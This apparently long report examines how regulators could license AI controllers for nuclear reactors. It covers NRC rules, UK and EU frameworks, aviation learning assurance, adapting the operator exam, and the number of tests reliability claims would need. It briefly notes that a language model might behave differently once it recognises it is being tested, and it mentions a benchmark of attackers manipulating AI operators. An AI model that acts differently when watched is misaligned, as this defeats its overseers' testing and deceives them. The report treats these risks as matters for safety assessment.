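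But a plant that needs no correct actions could still be vulnerable to wrong ones, like the throttling of the injection pumps at Three Mile Island. For an AI controller, it matters more whether the worst thing it can do would break the limit than whether the plant can manage without its help. The NRC considers wrong actions elsewhere in the proposal, when deciding how strict a plant's drug and alcohol programme should be. It refers to "a credible operator or maintenance error" that could push the dose over 1 rem, and asks the public how to determine whether such an error is possible. The same test would make sense for an AI's commands.

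US law requires the NRC to license any individual who manipulates a reactor's controls, meaning the equipment that directly affects its reactivity or power. The proposed Part 57 would keep this rule, with exceptions for training. A learned policy isn't an individual and can't hold a licence, so it would presumably count as part of the plant, as an automatic rod controller does now, with a licensed person still responsible for the plant. Part 57 would also let automatic equipment change the reactor's output in response to outside signals, such as a change in electricity demand, which the NRC says its existing rules don't permit. The owner would need safeguards, which could be automatic protective features or a qualified person who watches continuously and can step in at once.

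The NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a summary for the public, lists autonomous operation among the things that applicants could include. Applicants would have to describe the design features behind any autonomous operation. But they would have to demonstrate that the reactor has the required safety features, such as passive cooling, by analysis, tests, a prototype, operating experience or some combination of these. A description might therefore be enough for the autonomous controls, unless the safety features depend on them.

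The definition of autonomous operation is also odd when applied to AI. The NRC explains it as performing operational and safety functions without relying on human intervention, external commands "or active control system input". Read literally, this describes a reactor that regulates itself through its physics. A reactor that relied on a learned policy to move its control drums wouldn't qualify, because the policy would be part of an active control system. The NRC may not have intended this, since it also mentions automated control systems when discussing changes in output. The final rule ought to make clear which of these two kinds of reactor it covers, because they need very different evidence.

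Much of the software evidence that a conventional plant must provide would become optional. Applicants could choose their own codes and standards if they justified them, so IEEE 603 would not apply automatically. They could also replace Appendix B with an industry-approved quality programme. Some human safeguards would remain, including a means for operators to shut the reactor down immediately. Operators could also depart from the licence conditions in an emergency, because the NRC says it "cannot predict every possible scenario". A learned policy that must stay inside a fixed envelope cannot make similar departures, and it probably should not be allowed to.

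The NRC calls remote and autonomous operation a likely "paradigm shift" and asks whether it should allow them for low-consequence plants, and what further requirements or guidance it would need. For a single reactor, there is a good argument that few further requirements are needed. If the public dose stays below 1 rem whatever the controller does, the controller's reliability is mainly the owner's problem. But the NRC's cost estimate assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years, many of them with standardised designs. If hundreds of identical reactors ran the same policy, a single flaw could affect all of them, and an entry criterion applied to each reactor separately would not account for that risk.

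The NRC has already finalized Part 53, a broader framework for advanced reactors of any size. It did so in March 2026, more than a year before its legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Part 53 is optional, so developers can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52, which the NRC wrote with large water-cooled reactors in mind, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Part 53 introduced the general licence for operators that Part 57 also uses, and it similarly separates plants that need human action to limit an accident from those that don't. The main difference is that Part 53 also covers large, complex reactors and relies on a fuller risk analysis, while Part 57 uses simple limits on dose and fuel.

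### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) mostly sets goals and leaves the plant's owner to argue that it has met them. The owner must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and explain how in a safety case. For computers in safety systems, ONR's assessment principles call for two kinds of evidence. The first is "production excellence", or good practice throughout development, usually judged against standards like IEC 60880. The second is independent confidence-building, in which people outside the development team examine and test the finished product.

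This suits a learned policy better than a fixed list of clauses would. An owner that couldn't trace a network's weights could admit it and offer an alternative, such as much more independent testing or a conventional system that limits what the network can do. ONR would have to decide whether that was enough. ONR also signed the three-country paper that found no method for quantifying an AI component's failure probability, so an owner would find it hard to justify a claim that the probability was very low.

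The EU's AI Act is more specific about AI but probably covers less of a nuclear plant. It treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running certain critical infrastructure, including electricity supply. The maker must manage risks throughout the system's life, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. For infrastructure, the maker assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July delayed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

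The Act's requirements probably don't cover a reactor's controls. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 directive on critical entities. That directive's preamble includes the electricity-transmission parts of a nuclear plant but excludes the specifically nuclear parts, which come under the Euratom Treaty and other nuclear law. The term "safety component" is also ambiguous. One article of the Act includes any component whose failure endangers people, which would include a feedwater controller. But the Act's preamble describes the safety components of infrastructure as protecting it without being necessary for it to function, and a plant needs its feedwater controlled. So the Act might apply to an AI that monitors a turbine for dangerous vibration, but not to one that runs the reactor. A regulator in an EU country couldn't rely on the Act for the evidence it needs.

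### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators met the traceability problem too, because airlines' flight software also has to trace to requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed an approach called learning assurance, which extends the careful checking of code to the data and the training. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, gives the fullest account. Applied to a feedwater controller, the process would go roughly like this:

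1. Define the operating envelope, which EASA calls the operational design domain. It would give a range for each quantity that affects the controller, such as reactor power, water level, feedwater temperature and the number of working pumps. It also has to cover combinations, since low power with one pump out may be harder than either alone.
2. Work out what data the envelope requires. The developer sets targets for how many examples should come from each region, how accurate they must be and where they may come from, then checks the data against those targets and fills the holes.
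3. Set aside test data that the training team never uses. If developers keep adjusting a policy until it passes a particular test, passing no longer says much about new situations.
4. Train the policy, and record the method and settings well enough for someone else to repeat it.
5. Show that the policy generalises, meaning that it works on situations inside the envelope that were not in its training data.
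6. Test it again on the computer that will run it in service, because converting a network to smaller hardware can change its outputs.

Generalisation is the step with the most mathematics. If a policy fails in a share p̂ of n independent tests, and its true failure rate in service is p, then a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) gives

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2·e^(−2nε²)

For 95 percent confidence, the margin ε is √(ln 40 / (2n)). For Lee and colleagues' 2,000 runs of their language model, ε is about 0.03, so a measured success rate of 97.4 percent supports a true rate of at least about 94 percent. The formula holds only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the policy will meet in service. Strictly, those 2,000 runs support an envelope with only one starting position for the rods. A reviewer following the steps above would have found this limit at step 2, before any testing.

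Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this process very well because it has no fixed set of training data. The policy's own actions determine which situations the simulator produces. If a policy quickly learns to keep the water level steady, its training will include few examples of very high or low levels, which are the ones a regulator cares about most. A developer could set requirements for the simulator and the starting conditions, and count how often training visited each part of the envelope. But EASA's 2024 paper left reinforcement learning for later, and it didn't cover the highest level of automation, where the machine acts without a person being able to supervise each decision. An autonomous reactor would most likely have both features.

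A joint standard from the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to turn similar ideas into a process that aircraft makers can follow for certification. Its first edition covers models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. So in principle, the aviation work would fit Lee and colleagues' worked examples better than the reinforcement learning at Purdue.

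Outside aviation, the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469 connects AI with functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment meant to prevent accidents. It grades a use of AI by its effect on a safety function. AI that makes decisions within the function ranks highest. AI outside the function that can still affect it, for example by making the plant need that function more often, ranks lower, and AI properly separated from the function ranks lowest. A feedwater controller would be in the middle group, because poor control leads to more reactor trips. The report also separates AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. The last category gives reviewers a recognised basis for rejecting a proposed use.

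| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Published in March 2024 as guidance, not binding |
| EASA's proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Put out for consultation in November 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Still a draft in late 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024; informative, with no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor, which is to contain requirements | In preparation in 2025 |

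None of these documents is binding on nuclear plants, but a nuclear regulator could ask for the same evidence. The data-quality guidance that the Southwest Research Institute recommended to the NRC would be an obvious place to request it.

### Do the current rules suffice?

NRC staff have mostly said that existing regulations can accommodate AI. Matt Dennis, the data scientist who presented the working group's results, said at a Washington event that the regulations "are fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), though the agency was also looking at more concise requirements. Supporters of small reactors want lighter rules. Several told the NRC that microreactors whose accidents would have little effect beyond the site should go through a process like the one for research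 reactors, and Part 57 largely provides one.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, who both have a background in the safety of critical software, disagree. Their 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, *Fission for Algorithms*, argues that the rush to power AI data centres is weakening nuclear regulation. It also objects to using generative AI to write licensing documents. One of its reasons is that a safety analysis is valuable because engineers discover hazards while writing it, whereas a language model skips that work and may add errors that are hard to spot in a plausible document.

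The two sides are partly talking about different things. Khlaaf and Guerra's case against AI is mainly about paperwork, so a small frozen network might still be able to adjust a feedwater valve safely. But their point about process applies fairly well to controllers. Engineers who write an explicit control rule have to think about what should happen at each limit. If they train a policy instead, they can leave much of this to the training program, and a hazard that the reward formula leaves out may go unnoticed.

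The argument made by supporters of small reactors depends on the reactor being unable to do much harm, so it does not support putting a learned policy in charge of a large plant with 100 tons of fuel. The NRC's finding of sufficiency covers every use of AI from document search to control, and these uses need very different amounts of evidence. The earlier reviews of machine learning that Dennis cites as a guide dealt with software that checks whether a plant's sensors have drifted and does not control anything.

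On control, the critics seem closer to the truth. The rules have room for a learned policy outside the safety system, with no obvious need to change them first. But an applicant who wanted to give such a policy real authority over a large reactor would find no accepted substitute for traceability and no settled requirements for training data, and the plant's startup tests might not mention the AI. The pilot programme that the Southwest Research Institute recommended could show how serious these gaps are. If the NRC took one small frozen network with a stated envelope through a full mock review, its staff would have to decide what a complete application looks like.

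## Would an AI that passed the human operators' examination be qualified?

Passing the NRC's examination for reactor operators would mean less for an AI than for a person, because examiners can take a lot for granted about a person before the test begins. The examination is still a natural one to propose for an AI that will do part of the crew's work, since the NRC has examined operators for decades and has barely begun to assess learned policies. An AI that failed would be a poor choice for that work.

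### How a person qualifies

Part 55 of the NRC's regulations requires a licence for reactor operators, who work a reactor's controls, and for senior reactor operators, who direct the operators. Examiners test both under the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021), whose twelfth revision dates from September 2021.

Applicants first complete their plant's training programme, which typically takes about 18 months. The industry's own training academy sets the education and experience they need, and time spent running a military reactor can count. Part 55 requires the plant's owner to use a "systems approach to training" but doesn't set a number of simulator hours. The regulations define this approach in five steps: analyse the job, derive learning objectives from it, build the training around them, test trainees on them, and revise the training based on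 how people later perform at work. Applicants must also make at least five "significant control manipulations", which are clearly visible changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, on the plant or on a simulator that copies it.

The examination has three parts, and applicants must pass all of them.

| Part | What an applicant for a reactor operator's licence does | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
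| Written examination | Answers multiple-choice questions for up to six hours | At least 80 percent, with no rounding up |
| Walkthrough | Performs 15 separate tasks: 4 administrative, 8 on control-room systems and 3 out in the plant | A set standard for each task, sometimes with a time limit |
| Simulator test | Works in a crew through two or three scenarios of 60 to 90 minutes each | Examiners' grades for diagnosis, use of procedures, control of the plant and communication |

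The NRC calls each walkthrough task a job performance measure. For example, an applicant might have to start an emergency diesel generator and bring it to a stated load. In four to six of the 11 tasks on plant systems, the normal method stops working partway through, and the applicant must notice and switch to another approved method.

The simulator scenarios contain critical tasks, which a crew member must perform correctly to keep the plant and the public safe. Each task needs a cue to act, feedback on whether the action worked, a way to succeed, and a measurable limit. The NRC gives an example of a bad limit: "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi), start pump XYZ". An operator who didn't start the pump until the pressure was zero would still have complied. A developer writing requirements for an AI controller could easily make the same mistake.

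Licensed operators keep training in cycles of no more than two years, with an operating test every year and a written examination in each cycle. When the NRC itself gives the requalification test, it normally uses five walkthrough tasks and two scenarios of about an hour. Operators also have a medical examination every two years.

Some of this may change. The NRC slides *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) estimated that the agency would propose a revised Part 55 in April 2026. The revision doesn't seem to be in the large package of rule changes that the NRC issued on 1 July, since Part 55 isn't among the eight parts of the regulations that POWER lists as affected.

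In Britain, by contrast, ONR does not examine or license individual operators. Every nuclear site licence requires the owner to use suitably qualified and experienced people and to appoint "duly authorised persons" to control operations, and ONR inspects the arrangements. A British owner who wanted to use an AI would have no national examination to give it and would have to work out a suitable test from the job.

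### A steam generator tube rupture

If one of the thousands of thin tubes in a steam generator breaks, radioactive primary water pours into the secondary loop, which has relief valves that open to the atmosphere. The leak continues as long as the primary pressure is higher than the pressure in the damaged generator. So the crew has to isolate that generator, cool the reactor through the others, bring the primary pressure down, and stop the injection pumps before they fill the damaged generator with water.

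The scenario below is invented but follows the NRC's rules. Those rules favour failures with warning signs and require at least one equipment failure after the crew has started its emergency procedures.

| Event | What the examiner looks for in a person | What to record as well for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A small leak starts in generator B at full power | The applicant notices rising radiation, names the right generator and begins a shutdown | Time from the first abnormal reading to the right diagnosis, and the diagnosis when the radiation monitor is dead |
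| The tube breaks | The applicant checks that the reactor has tripped and injection has started | Every command, including any that would interfere with the protection system |
| Generator B's steam isolation valve sticks open | The crew stops feeding B and closes the other generators' isolation valves instead (critical task) | How close the plant came to the limit |
| The reactor is still too hot to lower its pressure safely | The crew cools it through the other generators' relief valves, within set temperature limits (critical task) | The largest overshoot, and the result when one of those valves also fails |
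| Primary pressure approaches that of generator B | The crew checks the conditions for stopping injection and stops it before B fills (critical task) | What it does when one condition isn't met |

In the last task, operators have to turn off the injection pumps, whereas at Three Mile Island they should have left them running. The right choice depends partly on how far the primary water is below its boiling point. A good examination for an AI would therefore pair this scenario with one that starts the same way, but where the water is close to boiling and injection has to continue. An AI that stopped the pumps in both would have learned a sequence of actions without learning the conditions that justify it.

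Some of the NRC's scoring rules would work well for an AI. If an applicant starts to make an error and a colleague corrects it, the examiner still counts the error. Examiners should likewise score an AI on the command it first issues, even if a runtime guard or a person then blocks it. Examiners can also add critical tasks after a run if the applicant needlessly created a threat to safety that nobody planned for. This would be even more important for an AI, which may make mistakes that no examiner would anticipate. A scoring program that checked only the planned tasks would miss them.

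Follow-up questions are harder to transfer to an AI. An examiner can ask a person why they closed a valve, but a learned policy can't answer, and a language model's answer may not describe what led to the action. However, the NRC doesn't accept "understanding" as the standard for a critical task, because examiners can't measure it objectively, so the most important part of the score already depends on actions.

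### How language models have done

The most direct attempt so far used only written questions. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested a model on the Generic Fundamentals Examination, a 50-question multiple-choice test on reactor theory, thermodynamics and plant components. The NRC gave this test separately until 2021 and, according to its slides, now covers the material within each plant's own examination. The study used all 14 versions from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for pressurised water reactors and seven for boiling water reactors.

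The researchers chose Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters that can run on one workstation, because plant owners often aren't allowed to send plant information to an outside company. They tried to improve it in two ways. In fine-tuning, they trained it further on 3,577 questions from the NRC's public question banks, each with a step-by-step explanation by a stronger model that had seen the correct answer. In retrieval, a search program found relevant passages in Department of Energy handbooks and added them before each question.

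| Version of the model | Questions correct | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.94% | 0 of 14 |
| Best version with retrieval only | 64.56% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned only | 75.61% | 4 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, with the better retrieval method | 79.77% | 8 of 14 |

Eight passes in 14 is about what a borderline candidate would get. Someone who could answer exactly 80 percent of all such questions would pass a 50-question paper about 58 percent of the time. Hwang and colleagues likewise write that the model approaches an operator's command of the fundamentals but doesn't reliably achieve it, and they recommend it only as an assistant. A larger commercial model might well do better, but they didn't test one.

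The paper also has no questions on plant-specific procedures or emergencies, and the model didn't have to operate anything. Other researchers have built simulated control rooms for language models, but the simulated plants are very simple. The one in *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests whether an attacker can manipulate AI operators over several messages, has 14 continuous variables and uses no data from a real plant. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) uses a simulator built with a software library for video games. These simulators may be good enough for studying how AI agents share information or respond to pressure, but they can't replace the plant-specific simulator that an NRC examiner uses.

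Multiple-choice questions may also overstate a model's knowledge, since guessing alone gets 25 percent. In December 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute published a test of the leading models on electricity-grid questions, some of them open-ended. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 came first, but the results were poor overall. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are probably out of date.

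### When the examination is in the training data

The NRC publishes much of its examination material. Its two question banks for the fundamentals paper contain 4,289 questions, past papers are public, and examples of simulator scenarios appear in its public library two years after use. A language model trained on a collection of NRC documents like Atomic Canyon's could therefore have already seen the test questions and answers, a problem called contamination. A high score might then show only that the model remembered the answers.

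People study the question banks too, but hardly anyone can memorise 2,000 technical answers without learning some of the physics. A language model might be able to memorise them without learning any.

Hwang and colleagues handled this problem carefully. They found that 573 of the 700 questions on their 14 papers matched a bank question word for word. This was expected because the NRC took 40 of every 50 questions straight from the bank. They removed the matching bank questions before fine-tuning. Among the test questions with no exact match, they found 93 that strongly resembled something in the training set. Leaving those out raised the best score only from 79.77 to 79.80 percent.

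So the fine-tuning probably didn't expose Gemma to the answers. However, the check doesn't cover Gemma's original training, which could have included online copies of the papers. Its low initial score suggests that it hadn't memorised many of them, but fine-tuning might have made it easier for the model to produce answers it had partly memorised. Ruling this out would require testing it on questions written after its training ended.

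Simulator scenarios have the same problem. The NRC requires each one to be new or significantly modified, which means, among other things, that at least two events didn't appear in the plant's previous two examinations. Two new events are enough to surprise a person who has practised on a few dozen scenarios, but they may not surprise a model that has trained on every published one. A learned policy that can't read could still have practised on every malfunction the simulator offers. An examiner would need to withhold some malfunctions from the developer and add others that the developer has never had.

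The simulator's computer can also leak the test. The NRC warns that saved snapshots, lists of active malfunctions and remote screens could reveal a scenario in advance. A person would have to look for these, but an AI with a data connection to the simulator might receive them along with the plant's measurements. The AI should get only the signals the real plant would send it.

Retakes are another weakness. A person who fails can reapply after two months, then after another six months, and after that every two years, and each new application must describe the extra training. A developer, however, could produce a new version of a model every day. Suppose a model's true score on the fundamentals questions is 70 percent. It has about an 8 percent chance of passing any one 50-question paper. But if the developer tried 20 versions of the same quality, each on a different paper, there would be about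 an 80 percent chance that at least one passed. A regulator should require the developer to declare every attempt and should count the failures.

### Why a few scenarios are enough for a person

The simulator test provides very weak statistical evidence. Three passes out of three are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63 percent. The NRC can accept so few passes because it has other reasons to trust the applicant.

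One reason is that a person who has one skill usually has related ones. An operator who copes when feedwater pump A fails will almost certainly cope when pump B fails. People also tend to notice when they're confused, and they know many things that the examination doesn't cover, for example that a sensor reading zero may have a broken wire. An examiner can therefore test a few skills and infer the rest.

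This inference looks doubtful for a language model. In Hwang and colleagues' tests without retrieval, fine-tuning raised the score on text-only questions from 47 to 78 percent, but the score on questions with a diagram fell from 71 to 65 percent. There were only 136 diagram questions, so the fall could be chance, but one would expect a student who had learned that much about pumps and reactors to do better on the diagrams too. On the 2015 boiling-water exam paper, the best version scored 68 percent, over 11 points below its average for that reactor type, while the original model was less than 4 points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues think the fine-tuning questions had left out some of the topics. An examiner who used a different exam paper would not have found this gap.

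Supervised experience is another reason to trust human operators. Instructors watch a trainee for months, in many situations that no examination covers, and a senior manager at the plant has to certify that the applicant has met all the owner's requirements. When someone asks to skip the examination, the NRC has treated 520 hours as a licensed operator at a comparable plant, within the previous two years, as "extensive" experience. In about three weeks, an AI could build up 520 hours of shadow operation, in which staff record its outputs without carrying them out. Most of those hours would be uneventful, though, and instructors learn about trainees from their questions and reactions to correction as well as from their results.

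Fitness-for-duty rules cover illness, alcohol, drugs and fatigue. An AI does better than a person here, since a policy with frozen weights works the same way at four in the morning as at noon. But other things can make it unfit, such as a software update, a failing chip or a recalibrated sensor. The plant could check for some of these problems by running a fixed set of test inputs at the start of each shift and comparing the outputs with stored ones.

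Finally, the rest of the crew can catch an operator's mistakes. They could catch an AI's mistakes too, but only if they had the time and information to check its work. If an AI replaced the whole crew, several copies of the same model could check one another, but they would probably miss most of the same mistakes.

### An examination for an AI

An AI would need to be tested on many more scenarios, which an independent examiner could generate by computer. Many training simulators can already run scripts that start a malfunction at a set time or when the plant reaches a certain condition. For the tube rupture, an examiner could vary which of the four steam generators breaks, the size of the break (five values), the starting power (five), the component that fails afterwards (ten) and when it fails (four). That makes 4,000 versions. At 90 minutes each, they would take 250 days on one simulator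 running nonstop in real time, so the examiner would need several simulators or a faster one, and would have to show that the faster one was accurate enough.

These scenarios should also be harsher than the ones for people. The NRC advises scenario writers not to let one failure completely hide another, and not to have several pipes break in the same scenario without a common cause such as an earthquake. That makes sense for people, because a scenario that everyone fails can't separate good applicants from bad ones. But an examiner testing an AI wants to find the conditions in which it fails, including hidden and unlikely ones. Some runs should also be long and uneventful, to test whether the AI leaves a plant alone for 12 hours when it is running normally.

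A large share of the runs should include misleading instruments. A level sensor could freeze at a believable value, or two sensors could drift together so that they agree but are both wrong. A valve light could show the command sent to the valve instead of its actual position, as at Three Mile Island. The AI should get credit for comparing the suspect reading with other evidence. For example, if the relief valve's light indicates that it is closed but the pipe downstream is hot, the valve is probably open.

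Some test scenarios should also include conflicting procedures. During the tube rupture, an alarm procedure might require the operator to restore the water level in generator B while the emergency procedure forbids feeding it. A trained operator knows that the emergency procedure takes priority. The examiner could then present a conflict that the priority rules don't resolve, where the right response is to put the plant in a safe condition and ask a supervisor.

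The hardest thing to test may be whether the AI recognises that it has left its operating envelope. For a feedwater controller limited to between half and full power with all the main pumps running, the examiner could lower the power slowly past 50 percent, stop a pump, or make a sensor read 55 percent when the true power is 45. In each case the AI should hand over to the crew within a stated time and leave the plant in a state they can manage. The examiner has to count unnecessary handovers as well as missed ones, because an AI that handed over at every alarm would miss none but be useless. The NRC's critical tasks must always be achievable, but in some of these runs the AI should have no way to succeed, so that all it can do is recognise the problem early.

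A different examination format could build on the NRC's existing interim guidance for considering proposals to test operators by methods other than those in NUREG-1021. The guidance was written for human operators, but it shows that the agency will consider a different test if an applicant can justify it.

### Should the human examination be the minimum?

There's a reasonable case for making an AI pass the existing examination first. Regulators and the industry already accept the standard, the written part would cost almost nothing, and the examination would screen out weak models early. A model that gets a fifth of the fundamentals questions wrong shouldn't be choosing how to cool a reactor, whatever its developer says about its other abilities. It would also be hard to explain to the public why an AI was exempt from a test that every human operator must pass.

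The objection is that the examination wouldn't show whether an AI can run the plant. The written paper is useful for people because knowing the physics tends to go with being able to operate the plant, but an AI can have either ability without the other. A small learned policy for feedwater might control the valve very well without being able to answer a single question. A language model could answer every question and then misread a gauge. It might also behave differently once it recognised that it was taking a test.

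I think the objection is right about what a pass would prove, but it isn't a good reason to drop the test for an AI that would do the crew's job.

Such an AI should be ruled out if it fails either the written examination or the simulator test, before anyone spends money on thousands of generated scenarios. The larger examination shouldn't demand perfection, since licensed operators make mistakes too, but its pass mark must be based on the harm a failure could do, not on the 80 percent the NRC requires of people. The written examination is irrelevant for a narrow controller, such as the feedwater policy. Its developer should go straight to generated scenarios that cover the controller's task, the faults that could affect it, and the handover to the crew.

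## How reliable must the AI be, and how many tests would show it?

An AI that took over the crew's emergency response at a large reactor might be allowed to fail in about one of every 10,000 emergencies. To show with 99 percent confidence that the AI is this reliable, its developer would have to run about 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. The calculations behind both numbers rest on assumptions that are harder to meet for an AI than for the protection software that nuclear engineers have tested this way.

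### From a plant goal to a target

Regulators often judge a plant by its core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that badly damage the fuel. A common benchmark is one such accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Broken pipes, earthquakes and power cuts all contribute to that total, so failures of the AI controller can account for only part of it. Suppose the regulator allows the AI a tenth of the total, or one accident in 100,000 reactor-years.

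A demand is an occasion when the plant needs a safety function. The probability of failure on demand, p, is the chance that a system fails to do its safety job on such an occasion. If G is the plant goal, s is the AI's share and f is the number of demands per year, then

p ≤ s·G / f

If the plant loses its main feedwater once in ten years on average, and the AI must then keep the core cool, f is 0.1 and

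p ≤ 0.1 × 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.0001

The AI may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The limit would be 1 in 100,000 if the demand came every year, and 1 in 1,000 if it came once a century. If the AI handled several kinds of emergency, its combined failure rate across all of them would have to stay within the same share, so that f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … ≤ s·G.

This calculation pessimistically assumes that every AI failure damages the core. Independent protection would permit a less demanding target. The share of a tenth is also a policy choice. Another owner might argue for a half, or a regulator might insist on a hundredth.

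The AI also affects how often demands occur. A poor feedwater controller would cause more reactor trips, while a good one might make them rarer, and an owner could ask for credit for that. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the British regulator ONR, advises caution about such claims. It says that low-integrity control systems, taken together, should get credit for no more than about a tenfold reduction in risk in any one accident sequence.

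The same guide gives 1 in 10,000 as the best figure anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Without a strong justification, ONR allows a claim of only about 3 in 10. So a British owner who needed 1 in 100,000 couldn't claim it for one AI, however many tests it passed. ONR set this limit with conventional software in mind, and there is little reason to allow a more generous one for a learned policy, which a reviewer can't trace.

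### What human crews achieve

A human error probability is the number of times people get a task wrong divided by the number of times they are supposed to do it. If operators skip a step 3 times in 1,000, the probability is 0.003. For important actions in an emergency, risk analysts typically use values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, depending on the time available, the stress and how clear the instruments are. Real emergencies are rare, so many of these values rest largely on expert judgement.

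Simulators can supply some of the missing data. The NRC's SACADA database and South Korea's HuREX programme record how crews perform in simulator sessions, so analysts can compare the number of errors with the number of opportunities to make them. This works best for small, frequent tasks, such as reading a gauge, because a crew might perform hundreds of them in a week of training but face a particular accident only once.

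In an international study at the Halden simulator in Norway, 14 crews handled two versions of a whole accident, a steam generator tube rupture. When the rupture had its usual symptoms, one crew was too slow to isolate the damaged generator. When a steam-line break and missing radiation readings hid the rupture, seven crews were too slow. With so few crews, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.2 to 34 percent for the usual version and 23 to 77 percent for the hidden version. The crews also knew that they were in a simulator and that something would probably go wrong.

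"As good as a licensed crew" therefore can't be expressed as a single number. A fair comparison would test crews and the AI on the same scenarios with the same time limits. It would also need far more than 14 crews to measure a human error rate of 1 in 100.

A crew that failed once in 100 demands would also miss the target above by a factor of 100. Plants tolerate this because a crew's error can usually be corrected. Other equipment keeps working, colleagues notice the error, and the crew often has hours to recover. At Three Mile Island, an operator discovered after eight minutes that the emergency feedwater valves were closed. An AI should be allowed the same failure rate only if something or someone could still correct its errors in time.

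### Many copies of one mistake

Suppose 100 reactors each need a certain emergency response once every ten years, so the fleet needs ten responses a year. If human crews fail 1 percent of the time, independently of each other, there will be one failure every ten years on average. The chance that five or more of the ten responses in a given year fail is about 1 in 40 million.

Now suppose that the same AI runs all 100 reactors. There is a 1 percent chance that training left it with a flaw that makes it fail half of these demands. Without the flaw, it never fails. Its average failure probability is 0.5 percent, so it looks twice as good as the crews. But the chance of five or more failures in the first year is about 1 in 160.

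In a 1998 report for Britain's nuclear safety advisers, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield wrote that design flaws had replaced random breakdown as the major worry about computers, and that the right conditions would trigger such a flaw in every copy. Within a single plant, a software fault that stops one redundant channel will also stop every other channel that runs the same software, as the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* points out.

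Using different software in each channel helps less than one might hope. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. Their designers tended to make similar mistakes, and some inputs were harder than others for any program. Two policies trained in the same simulator from different random starting weights would probably fail in some of the same situations for the same reasons, though someone would have to measure how many.

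Human crews aren't fully independent either, since other crews with the same training might well have made the same mistake as the crew at Three Mile Island. Copies of an AI have one advantage, because a developer who learns of a mistake at one plant can correct it at all of them, perhaps within days. But that wouldn't help if a grid disturbance or a bad software update affected many plants on the same afternoon.

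Matching a licensed crew is a sensible minimum, because there is little reason to accept an AI that does worse. But a regulator should also hold the AI to the stricter target from the plant goal, and should consider the whole fleet when choosing the AI's share. At one accident per 100,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one every 1,000 years, and a flaw in their shared policy could cause several accidents at once.

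### The zero-failure formula

If an AI's true probability of failure on demand is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator wants this chance to be small for any AI that misses the target. For a confidence level C, such as 0.99, the requirement is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and solving for the smallest n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0001 and C = 0.99, n is 46,050. The times in the table assume that each test lasts two hours.

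| Claim | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence | Time for 99% on one real-time simulator | Time for 99% on 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 38 days | 2 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1 year | 10 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 10.5 years | 4 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 105 years | 38 days |

A full-scope simulator, with its replica control room, would be far too slow to test the larger reliability claims. An AI doesn't need the room, so a developer could run many copies of the AI and the plant model in parallel. University of Bristol researchers have proposed massively parallel tests of conventional safety software on simulated hardware. In an account of its own impact, the university says these tests could break current limits on reliability claims. Any difference between the simulator and the plant would weaken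 all of these reliability bounds.

Hoeffding's inequality, the general formula EASA's approach suggested, would require about 184 million tests for a margin of 1 in 10,000. The zero-failure formula requires far fewer because it applies only when no test fails.

ONR gives the same figure of about 46,000 tests, and says about 7,000 are enough at 50 percent confidence. The lower figure is for plant risk models, which use best estimates. It would be a poor basis for approval, since an AI that just missed the target would pass 7,000 tests about half the time.

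Even 99 percent confidence is easy to misread. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, warn against treating a system that has passed as if its failure probability were simply the target value. There is still a 1 percent chance that the true value is worse, and the test gives no hint of how much worse. They would rather predict what will happen in service. If every value of p is equally likely before testing, then after n passes the chance that the next m demands all succeed is

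(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

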